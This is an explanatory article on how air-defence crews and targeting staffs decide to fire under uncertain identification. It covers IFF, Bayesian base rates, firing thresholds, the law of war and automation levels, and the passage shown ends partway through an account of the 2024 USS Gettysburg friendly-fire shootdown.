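# Deciding to fire under uncertain identification and time pressure: human operators, automated weapons and AI-assisted targeting

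## How a decision to fire is made

An engagement decision is a decision whether to fire at a particular object, person or place. Armed forces often have to make it before they know for certain what they are aiming at, and they make two kinds of mistake. A missed threat is a failure to fire at something about to attack. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* held fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft's two missiles killed 37 sailors. A false engagement is firing at something that is not a lawful or intended target. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down with 290 people aboard. American Patriot missile batteries later destroyed two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and air-defence crews shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International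 Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

Computers do much of the work between the first radar echo and the launch. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, cite an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. The procedure is also unusually well documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American doctrine for air defence, sets out who may identify an aircraft, on what evidence, and who may then order a shot. (A newer edition appeared in April 2023. For the definition of combat identification, the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a change of one word.)

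### From echo to track

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft 150 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 800 kilometres an hour. It will be overhead in a little over eleven minutes. If it carries a missile with a range of 50 kilometres, the crew has seven and a half minutes before the ship is within range.

The first step is detection. A radar sends out pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's direction, distance, closing speed and usually its height. Software discards most echoes from waves, rain and birds. People affect what is detected by choosing where to put the sensors and how to set them, and an operator may still spot a faint echo that the software suppressed.

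A single radar echo is not enough to fire on. The software predicts where the object will be at the next sweep, looks for an echo near that point, and links it to the earlier one. The result is a track, a running record of one object's position, course, speed, height and assigned identity, with a number that other ships and aircraft can use to refer to it. Operators sort out cases the software handles badly, such as two tracks for one aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that participants sharing a track may see different identity information for it, depending on their data links and displays.

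The next step is to classify the object as, for example, an airliner-sized aircraft, a helicopter, a drone, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Software compares its speed, height and trajectory with stored profiles, and the operator accepts or corrects the label. The label can determine who decides whether to fire. Under the American doctrine, a single missile battery may normally engage a ballistic missile on its own authority, while permission to engage an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or someone higher. Misclassifying an aircraft as a ballistic missile can therefore move the decision to a lower level, where there is less time and fewer people to notice the mistake.

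### Evidence of identity

Identification asks whose aircraft it is. The usual answers are friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown.

The quickest evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). An antenna sends a coded radio query on 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies on 1,090. IFF has several modes. Mode 3, which military aircraft share with civil air traffic control, returns a four-digit code that a controller assigns and a pilot enters. The code does not prove who is flying. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, use encryption, so only a transponder loaded with the current key can answer correctly. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all the American services, resulted from an order to strengthen Mode 4 procedures.

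A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. A missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The transponder may be off or broken, the key may be out of date, the aircraft's wing may block the antenna, or the aircraft may be an airliner, which has no military key. The aircraft therefore remains unidentified, since a missing reply alone does not distinguish an attacker from a civilian flight.

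Crews therefore look at how the aircraft behaves. Its flight profile is its pattern of speed, height, climb and turn. An airliner typically climbs steadily to its cruising height and holds its course, while an attacker may come in low and fast or turn towards the ship. Crews can also check whether the aircraft is in an airway, a published corridor for civil aviation. Software can compare the track with airways and flight plans, but only those that someone has loaded. An aircraft in a corridor is not necessarily civilian, since military aircraft can fly there too. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff remind commanders that civil aircraft, including those an adversary operates, may use an international corridor until the proper authority closes it and publishes a notice.

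Radar emissions are the other main source. A receiver on the ship measures the frequency and pulse pattern of any radar the aircraft is using, and software looks for a match in a library of known radars. A fighter's targeting radar differs from an airliner's weather radar. The method fails if the pilot keeps the radar off. If the receiver can measure only the direction of a signal, the signal may be attributed to the wrong aircraft along that line. Libraries also have gaps, and the same doctrine describes friendly transmitters that appear as "unknown" or "hostile" to aircrews hunting enemy radars, who may then attack them.

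American doctrine groups this evidence under two headings. Positive identification relies on a physical observation, such as an IFF reply, a radar signature, a known point of origin or a pilot's visual sighting. Procedural identification relies on whether an aircraft follows the rules. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that does not may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. This method is quick and easy, but it means a navigation error can be treated as evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Crews can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association".

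Some systems can assign the identity automatically, including Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this reduces workload and saves time in crowded skies, but can also lead to friendly fire, firing on civilians and accidentally protecting the enemy.

### Permission, firing and assessment

American doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity to a track, the authority to commit (to send a fighter towards it or have a battery aim at it) and the authority to engage. One officer may hold all three, but engaging is still a separate decision, and identifying a track does not by itself give permission to fire on it.

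Standing instructions set the threshold for firing. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any track they have not identified as friendly. An aircraft that never answers the IFF query and strays from its airway could therefore be fired on under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", on the same evidence. Commanders know this when they choose the threshold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that in a mass raid it may be necessary to rely on weaker identification and risk more friendly fire so that no attacker gets through.

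Under the American rules of engagement, the test for self-defence is whether there is a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Commanders have a right and a duty to defend their units against either, though where time allows they should first try to calm the situation, for example with a radio warning. A crew can observe a hostile act such as a missile launch, but it must infer hostile intent from the same course, speed, height and emissions that served as evidence of identity. Knowing an aircraft's identity may also not be enough to establish intent, since in peacetime a crew may know that it belongs to a rival air force and still have no reason to think it is about to attack.

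If the order to fire comes, software computes the point of interception, selects a launcher and helps to guide the missile. A person presses the button to fire, unless someone has already switched on an automatic firing mode. With some missiles, the crew can still call off the attack after launch by destroying the missile in flight or ceasing to guide it.

The last step is assessment. The radar shows whether the track slowed, broke up or flew on, and the crew decides whether to fire again. This check usually reveals a miss, but it is poor at revealing that the crew fired at the wrong target, because a falling airliner and a falling bomber both look like a successful hit on the display.

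### Fixed sites and moving targets

Several of these conditions are the opposite when the target is a building. Planners choose a fixed site days, months or years ahead. Someone proposes adding it to the target list (a target nomination), and analysts assemble a record with coordinates, images and a statement of what the building is for. Other staff check the record against lists of protected sites, lawyers may review it, and a commander approves it. Software may search the imagery, match databases or rank candidate targets. On the day of the strike, the weapon flies to the recorded coordinates.

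Identifying a building as a target depends on information about how it is used, because it can't respond to a radio query or be identified by its movements. That information may have been wrong from the start, or it may have become outdated since someone last checked it. There is usually ample time to verify it, but the building's use can also change during that time. A barracks can become a clinic, for example, while its coordinates stay the same. The aircrew that releases the weapon may therefore carry out every step correctly and still hit the wrong target, because the target file was wrong long before the strike.

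Moving targets lie somewhere in between. A missile launcher that appears on a road during operations has no file prepared in advance. It has to be identified from drone video, intercepted signals or a report from the ground, and the crew must then keep track of it. If the launcher passes under a bridge and a lorry comes out, the earlier observation no longer justifies firing. American planners describe the work as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) applies the same chain to incoming air threats.

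### Manual, approved and automatic fire

Machines can take part in any of these decisions to very different degrees. The most useful question to ask about an arrangement is what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Mode | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | A person, using the tracks and data on the display | No shot |
| Firing only on human approval | Software proposes, a person accepts or refuses | No shot |
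| Automatic engagement with a human veto | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | The system fires |

Many writers speak instead of a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", but the meanings of these labels vary. Bode and Watts group approving a machine's choice with vetoing it, as "on the loop", because they argue that at machine speed the need for approval shrinks in practice to a brief chance to object. Their concern is fair for hurried crews, who may also trust the machine more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). Approval and veto rules still have different defaults, however. If the crew freezes, the weapon holds fire under an approval rule, which risks missing a threat, and fires under a veto rule, which risks a false engagement.

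Official statements also leave unclear what counts as human authorisation. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who told the House of Lords in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles. They also quote British doctrine from 2017, which describes Phalanx destroying incoming rockets in automatic mode. Both statements can be accurate only if switching on automatic mode counts as authorising the shots that follow.

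The argument for automatic fire is that some threats leave no time for anything else. Jones and colleagues, a student team at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated air defence with human decisions in a low-stress case, AI assistance in two moderate-stress cases and full automation under high stress. The design shows how planners match the level of automation to the time available. It is weaker evidence about what real crews can manage, since the team left the timing of human decisions to future work.

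The current American directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop, so it covers Phalanx in automatic mode. British doctrine in 2011 and 2017 called a machine autonomous only if it understood "higher-level intent and direction", which no fielded weapon did.

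A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. Whether a system counts as decision support depends on how it is used. Aegis is decision support while it only recommends, but under the US definition it becomes an autonomous weapon once the crew lets it fire on its own. Much of the regulation covers only autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack, provided they did not select humans as targets. Under such a definition, software that proposes a list of buildings or people to a targeting staff is not an autonomous weapon, however much the staff relies on it.

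### What the law requires

The law of war applies to all these arrangements, and its duties fall on the people who plan, decide and fire. The main treaty on these decisions is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, but its core rules on distinction and precautions also bind states as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives, not against civilians or civilian objects. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a staff with three weeks to check a building must do more to verify it than a crew with four minutes to judge an aircraft.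 Attackers must not strike even a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

When there is doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian and that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school or a house, is not serving a military purpose. The United States long denied that customary international law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

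This default is hard to reconcile with procedural identification, which allows a crew to treat an aircraft as hostile because it broke a rule and nobody could identify it. The two are compatible only when the breach, in context, is real evidence of an attack. Doubt about a track's identity, recorded as "unknown", does not alone make it a lawful target. A mistaken engagement is not always unlawful, however, because commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

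## Misidentification when real threats are rare

Misidentification means giving the wrong identity to something a crew or staff has detected, for example by mistaking an airliner for a fighter or an attacker for a friend. Other failures can also end in disaster, but they need different remedies.

A ship whose radar never picks up a low-flying missile has failed to detect it rather than misidentified it. A bomber crew that aims at a factory and hits a village has missed. Early in the Second World War, British investigators found that only a fifth of the bomber crews who reported attacking their assigned targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. A commander who orders a strike on a building he knows is a working hospital with no military use has identified it correctly and made an unlawful decision. Better guidance would have helped the bomber crew but would not prevent the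 strike on the hospital. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) concluded that a modern munition almost always goes where the crew aims it, and that in the overwhelming majority of friendly-fire cases the crew aimed at the wrong thing.

How often misidentification happens depends partly on sensor quality. It also depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are hostile, which better sensors do not change.

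### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence about a particular object. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of hostile objects for each one that is not hostile:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an object is hostile before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the object is hostile divided by its probability if the object is not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, and dividing the posterior odds by one plus the posterior odds gives the probability that the object is hostile. For example, odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, give a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

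The prior odds can be calculated from records of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile batteries in *Patriot System Performance*. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The prior odds were therefore 9 to 41,000, or about 1 to 4,600, which the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one.

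Suppose that an alarm goes off for 99% of missiles and 0.1% of friendly flights. These rates are illustrative and do not describe Patriot. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a missile attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which raises them from 9/41,000 to about 0.22, a probability of 18%. Counting gives the same result, since the alarm goes off for about nine missiles and for 41 of the 41,000 friendly flights. More than four in five alarms are false, even though the detector is right about at least 99% of missiles and at least 99% of friendly flights.

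Improving the detection rate hardly makes alarms more reliable. Even if a detector caught every missile, only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, because the 41 false alarms would remain. For 95% of alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 friendly flights to about one in 90,000, or less than half a false alarm in the whole campaign. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general condition: when true targets are few, flags become unreliable once the expected number of false ones is comparable to the expected number of true ones. Designers can cut false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but the detector will then usually miss more real targets.

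If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, with nothing else changed, about 96% of the same detector's alarms would have been right. The US Army had prepared for a war close to this one. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the Army deployed its Patriot batteries expecting heavy missile attacks, but the coalition then won control of the air and flew large numbers of its own aircraft.

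The Iraqi figures are rougher than the arithmetic suggests, because no battery saw all 41,000 sorties and many batteries could see the same flight. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every battery had observed every sortie, with an independent risk of error each time, even one false alarm per 90,000 observations would have produced about 27 false alarms. The risks are not independent, though, since an aircraft with a dead transponder will not answer any battery it passes.

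The share of correct alarms also depends on which missiles are counted. Nine missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, but an Army report quoted in *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) documents 23 launches. Using 23 raises the share to 36%.

The actual rate of false engagements was a twentieth of the illustrative one. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for decades, counts eleven engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. That is roughly one false engagement for every 20,000 sorties, but it still means that nearly a fifth of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

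### Adding more evidence

A crew would normally rely on more than a single alarm. If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so several weak indications can together provide strong evidence. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through an example with four sources: an IFF query, a visual sighting, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, and reports over a data network. His performance figures are arbitrary, but the example shows how the method works.

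In his example, 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones fail to answer the query, so a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of only 2.25. The strongest hostile readings from the other three sources have ratios of 5, 6 and 4. If all four point to an enemy, the combined ratio is 270. The table applies this ratio and the earlier one of 990 to different base rates.

| Share of objects that are hostile | Probability of hostility after the alarm (ratio 990) | Probability of hostility when all four sources agree (ratio 270) |
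|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 73% |
| 9 in 41,009 | 18% | 6% |

If every available source indicated that an aircraft was hostile, it would almost certainly be an enemy in an evenly matched air battle but, at the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft seen in Iraq, a friendly aircraft that several simultaneous failures had made appear hostile.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the sources are independent. Ralston points out that a report on the data network may come from an earlier sighting or electronic query. A crew that treats such a report as new confirmation counts the same evidence twice. He also puts neutral aircraft in the same class as friends. If most of the nearby aircraft in that class are airliners, which cannot answer an encrypted IFF query, a missing reply is about as common in that class as among attackers.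 Its likelihood ratio is then around 1, which leaves the odds almost unchanged.

A calculation can also go wrong because the list of possible answers omits the true one. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, illustrates this with a patient who has headaches. One doctor thinks migraine is 99% likely and stroke 1%. Another thinks allergies are 99% likely and stroke 1%. Since each doctor has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, the standard way of combining their opinions makes stroke certain. The method Farrell prefers assigns 99.99% to some cause that neither doctor considered. A Bayesian could avoid the absurd result by including "something else" from the start, so the incomplete list is more to blame than Bayes' rule. The danger is also real in air defence. In one of the 2003 shootdowns, according to Hawley, the crew fired at a missile track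 that radar interference had created, so there was no missile to identify as friendly or hostile.

### When to fire

Whether an 18% chance that an object is hostile justifies firing at it depends on the loss each mistake would cause. Let C_false be the loss from a false engagement, C_missed the loss from a missed threat, and p the probability that the object is hostile. Suppose for now that a correct decision causes no loss.

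If the crew fires, it makes a mistake only when the object is not hostile, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Firing is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

fire when p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

A standard result in decision theory is that the probability of a threat needed to justify firing depends on how bad a missed threat is compared with a false engagement. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed threat is ten times as bad, for example because the missile may carry a chemical warhead into a crowded base, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same reasoning to software that sorts cases into classes.

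The 18% alarm is above that threshold, so a commander who accepts those weights should order the crew to fire every time it sounds. Over the campaign, the crews would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft and engage nine missiles. If a false engagement counts as one unit of harm and a missed threat as ten, the total is about 42. Never firing would let all nine missiles through, for a total of 90. Firing at every alarm is less harmful unless a missed threat counts less than about 4.6 times as much as a false engagement.

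No commander would keep such a policy for long, and after the first few losses someone would look for better evidence or ground the aircraft. But the arithmetic shows that a firing policy can itself cause false engagements. Operators who read their displays correctly, obey their orders and judge the probabilities perfectly will still shoot down friendly aircraft at a predictable rate. For objects at the 9% threshold, ten of every eleven shots are mistakes. Investigators who examine a single shootdown therefore can't assume that someone was careless. They also need to know where the commander set the threshold and how many similar objects crews had let pass.

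The formula assumes that a shot at a real attacker always stops it. If interceptors work only half the time, firing prevents, on average, only half the harm from a missed threat, and the threshold in the ten-to-one case rises from 9% to 17%. The 18% alarm then barely justifies a shot. The formula also allows only two choices, firing or holding fire for good, whereas a crew with a few minutes to spare can wait for more evidence.

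Handing the decision to someone else is another option, but it has drawbacks too. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) examines when a robot should act on its own prediction and when it should defer to a fallback. It was best to act on every prediction when errors were penalised lightly relative to deferring, and to defer often when an error was penalised twenty times as heavily as deferring. The calculation assigns deferring a fixed penalty and ignores the chance that the fallback also fails. That chance would be hard to ignore in air defence, where the fallback is usually a busy person looking at much the same data.

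### Trading one error for the other

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Ralston shows this with his four sources, which can produce 54 combinations of readings. A firing rule lists the combinations on which a crew may fire. There are about ten million billion possible rules, but only 55 are worth considering. To find them, Ralston ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio. He starts with a rule of never firing and adds one combination at a time, beginning with the strongest evidence of an attacker, until the rule is to fire at everything. With the same sensors, any rule that stops more attackers than one of these 55 also hits more friends.

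The strictest rule short of never firing is to fire only when all four sources point to an enemy. With Ralston's invented figures, crews following this rule would fire on 2.7% of hostile aircraft and 0.01% of friendly ones. With nine attackers among 41,000 friendly flights, they should expect to shoot down about four friendly aircraft, and would have just over a one-in-five chance of engaging even one attacker. No firing threshold works well at that base rate with those sensors. Only better evidence, or fewer friendly aircraft near the batteries, would help.

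Armed forces set different thresholds for firing where the consequences of a mistake differ. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, US Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier in wartime treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not threatening. A single attacker that gets through could disable the carrier for a long time. Fighters defending a wide area in front of several more layers of defence assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until there is positive evidence against it. Shooting down a friend is just as bad in both cases, but letting an enemy past is less serious over a wide area because another crew will probably get a chance to stop it.

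Tank crews have their own reason to set a low threshold for firing, because the tank that shoots first usually wins and the crew's lives are at stake. In DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), an American cavalry officer complained that weapons could kill at a greater range than crews could identify a target, and that a crew that moved closer to make sure lost its advantage.

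Stricter rules can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve. As the rules tighten, fewer losses come from friendly fire, but past some point the enemy inflicts enough extra losses to outweigh the gain. In a possible example from the 1991 Gulf War, critics alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and that it later shot down an American jet. The Pentagon was uncertain what had happened but believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet, so the case is weak evidence for the curve.

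A clearer example is the Air Force's response to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. Hawley describes how the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. It also ended the false engagements. No more missiles came, but if they had, the same order might have looked like a disastrous mistake.

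### Disputed costs, changing odds and legal limits

The threshold formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and nobody can measure the costs objectively. Ralston treats them as commanders' subjective judgments about a specific time and place. Even the apparent scale of past losses depends on what they are compared with. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that some analysts would rather compare those 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which gives a figure well under 1%. The same study argues that a death from friendly fire damages morale more than a death from enemy fire, and can leave the surviving troops too timid. A commander who accepts this should give C_false a higher value than a simple count of lives would suggest, but it is hard to say how much higher.

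Commanders can also change how much harm a mistake would do. Brookings reports a proposal by Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, to let unmanned systems take more of the risk. A drone can hold fire and move closer to see whether a threat is real, because the worst outcome of waiting is a lost drone. If losing the drone is a tenth as bad as a false engagement, the probability of a real threat needed to justify firing rises to 91%. The proposal works only when the threat is to the machine itself, so it doesn't help a battery protecting a city.

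The base rate is uncertain too, and it can change within hours. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, an Iranian drone got through Kuwait's air defences and killed six American soldiers. Soon afterwards, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million* (2026) relays that account from unnamed sources of the *Wall Street Journal*. The US military confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences shot down the jets by mistake, but would not say whether a Kuwaiti aircraft was responsible.

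After the drone strike, the Kuwaitis had good reason to raise their estimate of an attack, but it was hard to know by how much, and for which objects. One drone getting through makes another drone more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that a group of crewed jets is hostile. A single base rate for all "threats" doesn't capture that difference. The Office of Technology Assessment found a similar effect in training exercises, where air-defence crews who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

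The law can prohibit a threshold for firing even when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains that Additional Protocol I defines an attack as "acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence", so the rules on targeting also apply to air defence. Those rules protect civilians, but they do not protect a force's own fighters from its own missiles. The principle of distinction therefore largely leaves commanders to decide whether to accept a higher risk of friendly fire to stop a missile attack.

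In the cost formula, a sufficiently dangerous threat can always outweigh the lives of an airliner's passengers. The legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt can't be outweighed in this way. Neither the Protocol nor the Pentagon's manual expresses doubt as a percentage, so lawyers can't name the exact probability at which a shot becomes lawful. But a crew that fires at a 9% probability of hostility judges the aircraft ten times more likely to be harmless than hostile. If that aircraft may be an airliner, it is very hard to describe the shot as resolving doubt in favour of civilians, however large C_missed is.

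## Ambiguous and degraded sensor data

The likelihood ratios used so far describe equipment in a known state. A crew can allow for the known failure rate of friendly transponders, but not for a fault in its own receiver that it doesn't know about. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea while the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning and the crew operating it believed it worked. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 using a radar that, by Iran's account, was misaligned with north by more than 100 degrees.

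### Four faults behind one symbol

Crews mostly work from symbols, one for each track. A symbol's shape and colour represent an identity, and a short line attached to it shows course and speed. An operator can usually call up more detail, but the symbol itself doesn't show how old the evidence is, where it came from or whether the sensor was working. Four different faults can therefore produce the same symbol, with no sign of a problem.

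A track reads "unknown" when an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF challenge, but also when the ship fails to receive the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of friendly aircraft answer and no hostile ones do. If the ship's receiver is working, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50, in favor of the aircraft being hostile. If the receiver is dead, no replies get through and the ratio is 1. If the crew thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the receiver is dead, it should use a ratio of about 8.5, because a friendly aircraft would seem silent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 11.8%.

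Sensor data may also conflict. An aircraft may send a friendly reply while its course and speed resemble those of an incoming missile. The display symbol can show only one identity, so an operator or a priority rule in the software has to choose, and the symbol doesn't show the evidence against that choice. Ships sharing the track may choose differently, which is one reason their displays can disagree.

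Outdated data was accurate when recorded but no longer is. When a radar misses an aircraft for a few sweeps, tracking software commonly extends the last known course, so the symbol keeps moving across the screen without new detections to support it. Stored records can stay out of date for much longer, as did the one that led to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Accurate data may be attached to the wrong object. If two aircraft fly close together, the software may swap their tracks or assign one aircraft's IFF reply to the other. The operator then sees a real reply and a real track that are wrongly linked. Something similar may have happened aboard the *Vincennes*.

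| Fault | What the operator may see | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | An ordinary "unknown" track | Query an aircraft already known to be friendly |
| Contradictory data | One firm identity | Display the rejected evidence, or compare screens with another ship |
| Outdated data | A smooth track or a complete record | Display the time of the last real observation |
| Data attached to the wrong object | A real reply or report beside a real track | Fix the object's position again with a different sensor |

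### Agreement from a common origin

A second source guards against these faults only if it could have disagreed with the first. A numerical example illustrates Ralston's warning about counting one sighting twice. Suppose the odds that an aircraft is hostile are 1 to 100 before any evidence, and two reports call it hostile, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 when taken alone. If the reports are independent, the odds become 1/100 × 10 × 10, or 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. If the second operator just repeated the first one's label from a data link, the second report would have agreed whatever the aircraft was. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at the 1 to 10 reached after the first report, which is a probability of about 9%.

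The general rule replaces the second ratio with one that takes the first report into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report, given the first

A crew often won't know whether a report is a copy. Suppose that each source, working alone, calls 90% of hostile aircraft hostile and 9% of the others, which gives the ratio of 10. Let r be the chance that the second source copied the first. The second report's ratio, given the first, is then:

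(r + (1 − r) × 0.9) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.09)

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio, given the first | Probability that the aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 33% |
| 25% | 2.9 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 15% |
| 100% | 1 | 9% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the second report was copied from the first halves its value as evidence. This is a problem for any force that shares tracks widely, because reports can be copied quickly over a data link and the copying is not always visible.

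Sources can also agree because one of them is wrong, even when neither has copied the other. GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, examined an incident of February 1991 in which American Apache helicopters went to look for enemy vehicles that ground forces had reported. The battalion commander, flying as gunner, found two vehicles but read the wrong grid coordinate from his navigation system. The error placed them north of the friendly line, at the location of one of the enemy sightings, so his position report appeared to confirm the report from the ground. The ground commander gave his authorisation on that information. The vehicles were an American Bradley and an M113.

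### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

The *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the ships around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The group was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation. The timeline below draws mainly on Air Force Times. Times are in Zulu time (Greenwich time), three hours behind Yemen, so the shots are dated late on 21 December although it was already the 22nd on board.

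| Time (Zulu) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The *Gettysburg* enters the Red Sea, four days after the carrier |
| 21 December, about 17:00 | The carrier's aircraft begin strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down |
| During the night | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships |
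| Shortly before 23:25 | Jets return to the carrier; on the cruiser the watch changes and a helicopter lands |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The *Gettysburg* fires one missile at each of two F/A-18F jets, hitting the first and missing the second |
| From 23:25 | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and a voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us" |
| The next five minutes, nearly | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

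An American official told TWZ, for *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night. The cruiser also shot down a friendly refuelling jet that was coming in to land. Its two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another friendly jet. The cruiser tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

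The ship's IFF system had been producing several of the four faults by itself. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of intermittent failures: some IFF returns on the display were stale, encrypted Mode 5 returns did not appear, and other returns did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that merges radar data from several ships and aircraft into one picture. When a return fails to correlate, a friendly reply appears on the screen but is not matched to a track. Intermittent faults are harder to catch than a complete failure because the system will sometimes pass a test.

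Link 16, the radio network over which American ships and aircraft exchange tracks, should have covered the gap, because each aircraft automatically transmits its own position and identity. The link went down for three hours but came back more than two hours before the shots, so the outage can't be the whole explanation. Investigators also found that the link's performance had been noticeably worse for weeks, and they listed a problem with the automatic position messages among the ship's deficiencies.

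The *Gettysburg* then reduced the coverage of its main radar while the helicopter approached to land, as cruisers do to avoid harming the aircraft. It restored full coverage only shortly before firing. An aircraft that leaves coverage can lose its track, along with any identity operators have given it, and may reappear as a new, unidentified object. The E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar aircraft, could have kept watch in the meantime, but its radar had a fault too.

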